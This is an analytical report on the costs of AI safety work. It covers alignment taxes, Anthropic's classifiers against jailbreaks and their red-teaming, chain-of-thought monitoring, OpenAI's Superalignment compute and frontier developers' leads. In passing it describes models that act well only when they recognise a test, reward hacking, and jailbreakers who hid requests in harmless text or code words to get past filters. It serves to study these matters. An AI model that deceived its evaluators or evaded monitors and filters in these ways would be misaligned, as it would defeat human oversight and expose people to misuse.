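A negative tax is encouraging only for the kind of alignment that users notice and like. Leike pointed out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the preference for InstructGPT does not account for content restrictions, which may add another tax when the model refuses legitimate requests. InstructGPT was also more obedient in ways its developers would not want. When asked to write something toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

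The comparison with an untuned model has also lost most of its commercial relevance. Instruction training is now standard, so a developer's rivals will have the same benefit. Only the capability it loses to additional alignment training could put it at a disadvantage.

### Alignment that the scores leave out

The models in these experiments had at most 175 billion parameters, and the recent ones at most 72 billion. Frontier models may lose less capability, as the larger models did in the 2021 coding tests, but that result came from adding a prompt. It is little evidence of what would happen when training a far more capable system to be honest about its aims. A frontier developer may also work on safety throughout training, which would leave no single point at which to measure the model's capability before alignment training.

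Most of the recent studies also check whether the training made the model safer, but only by counting harmful answers or refusals, which can miss hidden aims. A model might behave well whenever it recognises a test and pursue other aims when it doesn't. One training method could remove those aims but lower the model's mathematics score by three points. Another could teach the model to refuse requests for bomb recipes without lowering the score, but leave the aims in place. The second method would have the lower alignment tax and may well have the better refusal rate.

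Developers do look for this kind of problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, covers the model's capacity for sabotage, its awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The burden of such investigations is mostly staff time and delay, which a before-and-after comparison of test scores would not measure.

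## What do safeguards, testing and safety research cost a developer?

A developer also spends money, compute and time on safety in ways that don't change its model's test scores. Most figures for this spending come from the developers themselves.

The oldest estimate is Leike's guess, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, that aligning InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that money presumably went on people, data and experiments, since the main training run used so little compute. Leike thought that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. If so, the share could shrink as models grow, to 0.5–2% for a model that cost ten times as much to develop. But he noted that an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team, so the share depends partly on how much care the developer chooses to take.

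By the time Leike wrote his post, OpenAI could also produce "a pretty good model" within three months instead of nine, because it could reuse much of the data and code. These are one insider's rough figures, and OpenAI saved the time by repeating a known procedure. Leike expected developers to need AI help with tasks whose results people struggle to judge, and the tools for that were still at an early stage.

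### Filters against misuse

Anthropic has measured the cost of one kind of safeguard twice, about a year apart. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with Claude and block those in which users seek dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"), uses another model to generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The classifiers protect against people misusing Claude but don't protect against a model that has its own aims.

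*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one that checks what the user types and one that checks what the model writes. The pair added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) fell from 86% to less than 5%.

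The 0.38-point figure applies to a rule set that covered only chemical weapons. With a broader rule set that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype, which the researchers had tuned to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44%, so an assessment of the prototype alone would have made the safeguard look unusable.

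*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. It starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces while it answers. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together. In the paper's example, a probe needs fewer than 400,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), while even a small separate model needs about eight billion.

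The table compares the new system with the previous generation and two intermediate designs. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses hired testers found per million attempts.

| System | Compute overhead (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
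| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the old overhead, not of the cost of running Claude. The paper's headline saving, a factor of 40, is relative to the costly design in the second row; relative to the previous generation, the saving is a factor of about 29. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the new overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. That is plausible, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, but the safeguards in the two studies protected different models, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger model.

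The announcement's 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, overstates the improvement because the two rates measure different things. The older rate counted extra refusals per conversation under the chemical-weapons rules, while the newer one is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any it was right to flag. In the table, which compares the systems more directly, refusals are about a third lower than in the previous generation and slightly higher than in either intermediate design.

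Some users can also face more wrongful refusals than a low average suggests. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and the 2026 paper reports that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry student will therefore encounter the filter more often than someone who wants help with a cover letter.

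Anthropic measured all of these costs itself, on its own traffic. Government institutes in the UK and US tried to break versions of the newer system, but their tests did not measure its cost.

### The price of readable reasoning

One way to check a reasoning model for cheating or deception is to have a second AI model read its chain of thought, the intermediate steps of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, in almost every setting studied, this worked substantially better than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. This monitoring also tended to work better when the model reasoned for longer.

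A developer can choose between a large model that thinks briefly and a smaller one that thinks at length. The two can reach similar scores, but the smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor. It also needs more compute for each answer, and OpenAI calls this extra compute the "monitorability tax". If the large model uses 100 units of compute and the smaller one uses 150 to do equally well (invented figures), the tax is 50%. Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in the same unit.

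A developer with 150 units to spend could also let the large model think for longer. The large model would then do slightly better than the small one but be harder to monitor, so the same tax would take the form of a small loss of capability from choosing the small model.

OpenAI does not give a single percentage for the alignment tax. It trained each size of model only once and tested them on mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off may differ in other training runs or subjects. The comparison also leaves out the extra time users wait for an answer. The monitor also needs compute, and larger monitors that reason for longer generally catch more.

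A developer may be able to get some of the benefit more cheaply. In results it describes as preliminary, OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had just done, and reading the reasoning behind its replies, generally made the model easier to monitor. A developer could do this only for answers it wants to inspect more closely and spend nothing extra on the rest.

### Testing time

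The number of hours people work on testing is a poor guide to how many days or weeks it takes. For the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for jailbreaks, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these testers spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. That is about 26 hours each, so a group working in parallel could finish in a week. Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total, a small sum for a frontier developer, but this excludes its own staff's time.

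Some searches for weaknesses are hard to shorten by adding testers. In the 2026 tests, testers found only one serious weakness in the final system, and it took 30 hours. The one universal jailbreak (an attack that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field) against the single-classifier design took 100 hours. If Anthropic had given each tester three eight-hour days, both systems might have looked stronger than they were.

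Even long tests leave doubt about how secure a system is. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. At the previous generation's rate they would have found three or four, so the result is encouraging but could be partly luck. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A developer that stops testing early saves time but learns less about its system's weaknesses.

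Anthropic also ran the final system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, a trial it called a "shadow deployment". Customers were already using the model, so the trial didn't delay its release. If a trial like this had to finish before launch, it would be a time-to-deployment tax of one month. These tests cover only one safeguard, and a new frontier model goes through many other checks before release.

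The delay is easier to see when a company stops work altogether. OpenAI, for example, paused AI training for two weeks, according to an August 2026 headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* page.

### Compute and staff for safety research

The best-known figure for safety research comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The plan depended on compute because the team hoped to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a vast scale.

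The promise covered a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and none that it acquired later. If the company's compute then grew tenfold (a hypothetical figure), the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

The team apparently received much less than even this narrow reading suggests. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team's allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said that nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Under the last reading, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise.

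OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months. It did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but later told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said in it that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also said there that the compute was for superintelligence alignment, and described work on the safety of current products as separate.

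*Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, gives a more specific figure of 1–2% of compute for the team's share. This figure is second-hand, and the summary doesn't specify whether it is a percentage of all the compute OpenAI had or only of what it had secured by 2023. Kahn's sources were anonymous too, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Together, these accounts are good evidence that the team got far less than 20%, though they don't show how much OpenAI spent on safety as a whole.

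The team had about 25 members when it closed, but that number understates OpenAI's safety staff because other people worked on the safety of its current models. Staffing can also change quickly. By August 2024, at least eight more researchers had left after Leike and Sutskever, including the cofounder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

The share of staff or compute that a company devotes to safety depends on what it counts as safety. Building InstructGPT was alignment work, but it also gave OpenAI a model that customers preferred. Counting all of the staff time as a tax would overstate what safety cost the company, and counting none of it would leave out much of the work that alignment required.

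### One-off and recurring costs

Some of these costs arise once, others with every new model or every query. Over a given period, a developer pays roughly

*F* + *m* × *G* + *q* × *N*

where *F* is the cost of research and tools that it can reuse, *m* is the cost of aligning and testing each model, *G* is the number of models, *q* is the extra cost of each query, and *N* is the number of queries. Leike's 5–20% mixes the first two, since some of InstructGPT's data and code served later models. The classifiers' running costs and the monitorability tax belong to the third.

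For a popular product, per-query costs can become the largest part of what safeguards cost. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on running its models. A safeguard that adds 23.7% to that would cost $237 million a year, while one that adds 1% would cost $10 million. If the company spent $200 million on research that reduced the overhead from 23.7% to 1%, it would recover the money within a year. Companies that have decided to use safeguards therefore have a commercial reason to make them cheaper, but the saving gives them no reason to adopt safeguards in the first place.

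Research and testing cost a small developer more per customer, because it has fewer customers to spread the expense across. A market leader with ten times as many queries as its rival pays a tenth as much per query for the same research. The leader doesn't have this advantage with costs that rise with each query, unless its size also gets it cheaper compute.

One-off costs can also become recurring ones. A probe reads the internal activity of one particular model, so a developer will probably have to train a new probe for each successor. Developers may also have to rebuild their defences as attackers adapt. Within about a year of building classifiers to block jailbreaks, Anthropic paid to redesign them because testers had learned to scatter a dangerous request through harmless text, or to have the model answer in code words that looked innocent when read without the question.

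Leike pointed out that alignment research is a one-time expense if it finds a method that keeps working however capable models become. If each generation of models needs new methods, research becomes part of the cost of every model.

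## How long are frontier developers' leads?

In mid-2026 the two leading AI companies were at most weeks apart on public measures. The best Chinese models and the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were about four to seven months behind. A developer would have to fit any delay for safety work into a lead of this size. The gap between the companies' best systems may be longer or shorter, because some of those systems are unreleased.

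### Three ways to measure a lead

The most direct measure of a developer's lead is the time until a rival matches its score. If one company's model scores 80 on a test in January and another company's model reaches 80 in May, the lead in January was four months. Nobody knows this figure until the rival catches up, so a developer deciding whether to slow down has to forecast it. An easier measure is how long ago the leader reached the rival's current best score. The two figures agree only if the rival takes as long as the leader did to improve from that score to the leader's current one.

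Another measure is the gap on a capability index at a single date. The most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. In simplified form, it assumes that

expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known results, which lets it compare models that took different tests.

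Both measures normally rely on models the public can use. The third measure is the gap between companies' best in-house systems, released or not. This gap matters most for safety, because a developer has to decide whether to slow down once it has a dangerous system, which may be well before it sells one. An unreleased model can also speed up its owner's research. But outsiders can't test these systems, and even rivals may know little about them.

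### Weeks apart at the front

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models in turn held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

A model typically stayed in first place for seven weeks, but a company could lead for longer by releasing a better model of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row. GPT-5 led for only 61 days because OpenAI then released GPT-5 Pro, but no other company matched GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5's release. Globaia, which runs a dashboard using Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead has passed from one company to another. Epoch treats any higher score as a change of leader, however small the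 difference, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it ignored differences within the margin of error.

The table gives the best score in Epoch's June 2026 data for each of six developers.

| Developer | Model | Released (2026) | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
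| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied. They were 0.3 points apart, which is about a week's progress at the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, 14 points a year. Going by release dates, Anthropic took 47 days to catch up with GPT-5.5 Pro.

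These scores soon went out of date. A later reading on Globaia's dashboard puts the frontier at 174, and OpenAI has since launched another flagship. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it OpenAI's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". If the top model keeps changing every seven weeks, three or four models will take first place in any six months.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

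If OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, the lead that mattered would be their joint lead over everyone else. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January. An earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

The four-month figure uses a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up with an older closed one. Epoch recalculated the scores many times, each time with a different random sample of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must simply have the higher score, the lag is six months. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't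 always release their best models.

The gap between US and Chinese models overlaps with the gap between closed and open-weight models, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Every model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 onwards came from the US, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. A more recent estimate, by the independent blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. It put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score, or about six months behind when comparing trend lines.

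The same model was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on another popular index, from Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Kimi K3 is unusually strong, make up 58% of that index's weight. The ECI figure is the better guide to general capability, but a leader selling coding tools could lose customers well before it loses its overall lead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

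These figures all measure past leads. To forecast future ones, scaling01 extended the trend lines and projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a likely range of about nine to 14 months. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave just under nine months. A leader planning a pause needs a forecast like this, but trend lines can't predict a breakthrough or a change in chip supply.

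### Hacking skills

The lag on one skill can differ from the overall lag. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well two Chinese open-weight models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

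AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. That range understates the lag of the other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. However, on tasks that DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, its cost was $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

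AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and says they don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

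### Systems that outsiders can't test

Release dates can be misleading. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had had access to a version since 24 February. Mythos Preview's ECI score was about 161 by scaling01's estimate, with a range of 158 to 166. The best public model in Epoch's data on 24 February was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, at 155.9.

OpenAI led on public scores throughout March and April 2026. But Anthropic may have had a system as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro two months before OpenAI released it. The February version of Mythos may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, and OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.5 Pro internally for some time before releasing it. So it isn't clear which company was ahead in March, or by how much.

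Careful testing before release also makes a developer's lead look shorter than it is. If two companies finish equally good models on the same day and one spends an extra month on safety tests, that company will appear to be a month behind. scaling01 suggests that because US companies test more thoroughly, their true lead over Chinese companies may be about a month longer than release dates imply.

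A developer that overestimates its lead may lose it by pausing, and one that underestimates its lead may skip safety work it had time to do.

### How the leader got ahead

The length of a lead is also a poor guide to how much time there is for safety work overall. Suppose a leader and its rival would both reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months (all figures here are invented). If a chip shortage delays the rival by six months, the leader still arrives at month 24 and the rival arrives at month 30. If instead the leader speeds up by six months, it arrives at month 18 and the rival arrives at month 24. Both leads are six months long, but the faster leader has six fewer months to prepare. If the rival responds by speeding up by four months, it arrives at month 20 and the lead shrinks to two months.

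Speeding up does less harm early in development than later, because safety work is more productive once researchers can study something close to a dangerous system. A developer therefore has reason to save its lead for that stage, but this is hard if the lead depends on a secret method, which may become known within a year.

A slowdown by every developer can add months of preparation, but it can also shorten the later period when safety work is most productive. If developers stop training larger models but keep buying chips, they may advance unusually fast when they resume.

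### How leads leak away

Theft could end a lead fastest. A rival that stole a model's weights would have the model at once without paying to train it, though it would still need enough chips to run it. It wouldn't necessarily get the training data, the code or the staff's know-how, so the original developer might still build the next generation first. The thief could also avoid much of the alignment tax. AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training, and a developer can't monitor or withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's computers.

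Methods spread more slowly than stolen files. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. o1 had helped them by showing that the idea could work. But even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

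Knowledge spreads between companies when researchers change jobs or gossip with people at other companies, but this doesn't always favour the follower. Frontier companies also hire from their rivals, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Followers can also use distillation, which means training their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch thinks, on patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability several-fold. It works less well for much smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.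 A leader can limit distillation by keeping its best model in-house, but this makes its real lead harder to see.

### Rebuilding a lead with compute

A large advantage in compute can restore a lead that copying has eroded, because the leader can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A discovery that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold advantage unchanged, so followers catch up only if a technique helps them more than it helps the leader. Epoch thinks distillation does help followers more, but probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

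The advantage may not last. Chinese companies could rent or smuggle more chips, and eventually get them from domestic factories, although Epoch thinks the gap with the US is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. The gap could widen even if the ratio of compute stays the same, because companies with more chips can run more copies of their best AI systems to speed up their research.

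Compute protects OpenAI and Anthropic much less from each other, since both have a lot of it. Either could probably take a few months for safety work and stay ahead of most Chinese developers, but if only one of them did so, it would probably fall behind the other within weeks.

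## How many months of lead does a safety cost use up?

A safety measure that makes a model less capable uses up as much lead as the time it takes to win that capability back. To put the loss in months, divide it by the rate at which the frontier (the best models of the day) advances on the same measure:

months of lead used up = capability lost / capability the frontier gains per month

If the best models gain one point a month on some test and safety training lowers a model's score by two points, the developer loses two months of its lead. Such figures are calculated from trends and don't measure what any developer has lost.

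Strictly, lost points should be converted into months using the rival's rate of improvement, because the lead lasts until the rival catches up. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year and the rival gains 10. A two-point loss then uses up 2.4 months of lead, while the frontier's rate would give 1.7. The frontier's rate is a fair substitute when both companies improve at about the same rate.

### Points on a capability index

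Epoch AI has measured progress of 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index (ECI), and its earlier estimate was roughly 15. At those rates, one point takes 0.8 to 0.9 months to gain (12/15 to 12/14). In early September 2026 the top two models were about two points apart, or 1.6 to 1.7 months. A safety measure that took two points off the leading model would have left its developer level with its rival.

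The scores are too uncertain to support such a fine calculation. In a recent edition of the index, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That margin of about three points either way is equivalent to 2.6 months of progress, more than the gap between the top two models. Epoch's June data put the same model at 161.0, so a revision of the index moved its score by the equivalent of more than a month. The rate of progress adds less uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year in December 2025, which makes a point worth 0.7 to 0.9 months. A developer that compares two versions of its own model on the same tests can measure the loss more precisely, because much of the error affects both versions.

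The time needed to make up a lost point also changes. Before April 2024 the frontier gained about eight points a year, so a two-point loss took about three months to make up. The same loss now takes less than two months.

This doesn't make the alignment tax easier to bear, because faster progress also shortens leads in months. A two-point tax uses up a two-point lead at any speed. But a tax fixed in calendar time, such as a test that always takes three months, becomes harder to bear as progress speeds up. During those three months, a rival could gain two points when the frontier moved at eight points a year, and can gain three and a half at 14 points a year.

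### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Horizons grow by doubling, so Epoch AI takes their logarithm to get a roughly straight line. The months lost therefore depend on the proportion by which the horizon shrinks:

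months = doubling time × log₂(old horizon / new horizon)

If the horizon doubles every four months, halving it uses up four months of lead, whether it falls from 16 hours to eight or from two hours to one. A 20% cut uses up about 1.3 months, because it undoes about 0.32 of a doubling (log₂(1/0.8)). If the horizon doubles every seven months, the same cuts use up 7 months and about 2.3 months.

The index and the time horizon can give different results for the same model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 but by 40% on METR's time horizon in October 2024. A safety measure can also lower one much more than the other. A filter that wrongly stops a model at one step in every hundred would barely change its score on short questions, but it would interrupt about 63% of 100-step tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer plans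 to use the model for long research tasks, the time horizon is the better guide to how much lead the filter uses up.

### Extra training compute

Some safety methods may leave a model as capable as before but make it more expensive to train. The relevant trend is then the growth of effective training compute, which is the compute that goes into a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. A developer that needs a fraction *c* more compute must wait

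12 × ln(1 + *c*) / ln(15) months

for its effective compute to grow by that much. An extra 25% costs about one month, an extra 100% about three, and a tenfold requirement about ten. Large multiples cost less than they seem to, because every doubling costs the same three months.

The answer depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is hard to measure. If they become six times as efficient each year instead of three, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and the three costs use up only about 0.8, 2.4 and 8 months of lead. Slower hardware growth would make them use up more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew only that fast and algorithms improved threefold, the costs would use up about 1.2, 3.6 and 12 months.

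A developer can run its existing chips for longer instead of waiting for better hardware or algorithms. A three-month training run that needs 25% more compute then takes about three extra weeks, which is slightly quicker than waiting. But a run that needed ten times the compute would take 30 months, so waiting would be much quicker.

A handicap that stays the same from one model to the next uses up lead only once. If every model a company trains needs 25% more compute than its rival's, the company stays about a month behind where it would otherwise be, rather than falling another month behind with each generation. The same is true of a steady two-point loss on the index, as long as the weaker models don't slow the company's own research. Delays add up if the company can't start each generation until safety work on the last one is finished.

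### Compute taken from research during takeoff

Steady trends are least reliable during takeoff, when AI systems do much of the AI research themselves. Economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index, *F*, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

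In the model, a developer's total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. The developer puts 50% of it into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Capability then advances at the rate

*φ*(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

where *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research and *φ*(*F*) is how productive that research is when the developer's best model has capability *F*. The square root means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff, because better models do better research.

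The length of the takeoff follows in three steps.

1. Divide the rate of advance by *φ*(*F*). What remains on one side depends only on capability, and what remains on the other depends only on compute and the research share.
2. Add up both sides over the whole takeoff. The capability side comes to the same total for every developer, since all of them cross the same range. On the other side, the square root of compute doubles every 12 months, so the total is proportional to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1), where *T* is the length of the takeoff in months.
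3. Gan assumes that a developer with a 50% research share takes 18 months. Its total must equal that of a developer with any other share, which gives

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket is about 1.83. The productivity term has dropped out, so once the 18 months are fixed, the delay does not depend on the size of the speed-up from better models.

Cutting the research share from 50% to 45% makes the right-hand side 2.93, and the takeoff lasts 18.6 months, a delay of about 0.6 months. Cutting the share to 25% makes it last 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay is this short partly because compute keeps growing, so the slower developer has more of it when it reaches the later stages. Without that growth, the cut to 25% would delay the takeoff by 7.5 months.

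In Gan's model, moving five percentage points of compute from capability research to safety doubles the compute for safety but speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, because half of that learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Moving 20 points would use up three months of lead.

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan takes several of them, including the 18 months, from an example by the AI Futures Project. If research sped up in proportion to compute rather than to its square root, halving the research share would use up 5.4 months of lead. The length of the takeoff makes a moderate difference. Each point cut from the research share uses up 0.07 months in a nine-month takeoff, 0.11 in an 18-month one and 0.15 in a 36-month one.

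The delay also depends on how much compute a company already puts into research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and safety used about 6% of its research compute in one week of that year. If all the compute that didn't serve paying customers went to research, safety used about 4.4% of Anthropic's total. Doubling that share by taking compute from capability research would delay an 18-month takeoff by about 0.4 months, or 11 days.

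A developer can avoid even this delay by taking the compute from customers, though it then loses sales. In Gan's main example, safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8% and capability research keeps its 50%, so every capability arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff, about two months' worth. Taking the same compute from capability research instead would shorten the lead by about 1.2 months.

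Lost sales could eventually delay a developer too, because revenue helps pay for chips. Gan's model omits this effect by taking the growth of compute as given. That is reasonable over a year or two, since Anthropic says it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, but less reasonable over a longer period.

### Pauses early and late in takeoff

A developer that stops capability research for a month may lose much less than a month. In Gan's model its compute keeps growing during the pause, so it resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped. For a pause from month *s* to month *e*, the takeoff ends at the *T* that satisfies

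2^(*T*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(*e*/12) − 2^(*s*/12)

A one-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only 0.36 months, and a one-year pause at the start delays it by about 5.2 months. A one-month pause in what would have been the last month delays the end by 0.95 months, because little time is left to use the extra compute.

This depends on new chips continuing to arrive during the pause. If compute stops growing, for instance because a regulator also freezes new data centres, the developer loses as many months of lead as the pause lasts.

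A leader also gives up a far larger advantage by losing a month late in the takeoff, because capability grows faster then. At full speed in Gan's model, the first month of the takeoff covers about 1.3% of the capability index and the last about 25%. The second half of the index takes only about three of the 18 months. A rival one month behind is therefore almost level with the leader at the start, but about a quarter of the index behind at the end.

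A pause sets a developer back least early in the takeoff, but safety work is probably more productive later. Gan's results support spending heavily on safety early, because what is learned then reduces the danger at every later stage. But in the main version of the model, a month of safety research adds as much knowledge at the start as at the end, and that knowledge works equally well on stronger models. If lessons from weaker models don't carry over, a developer may have to pause when doing so sets it back most.

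### Running costs and parallel work

Many safety costs don't delay development at all. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, for example, added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, but they work alongside a finished model and don't make it any harder to train. Putting that 23.7% into the formula for training compute would wrongly give a delay of 0.9 months.

The classifiers' effect on the lead depends on where the compute comes from. If a developer uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, as in Gan's model, and wants to serve as many customers as before after adding the classifiers, it needs another 10.7% of its total compute. Taking all of that from capability research would delay an 18-month takeoff by about 1.4 months, which is more than the mistaken calculation gave. With the newer classifiers, which add roughly 1%, the delay would be a day or two. If the developer serves fewer customers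 or has spare chips, there is no delay.

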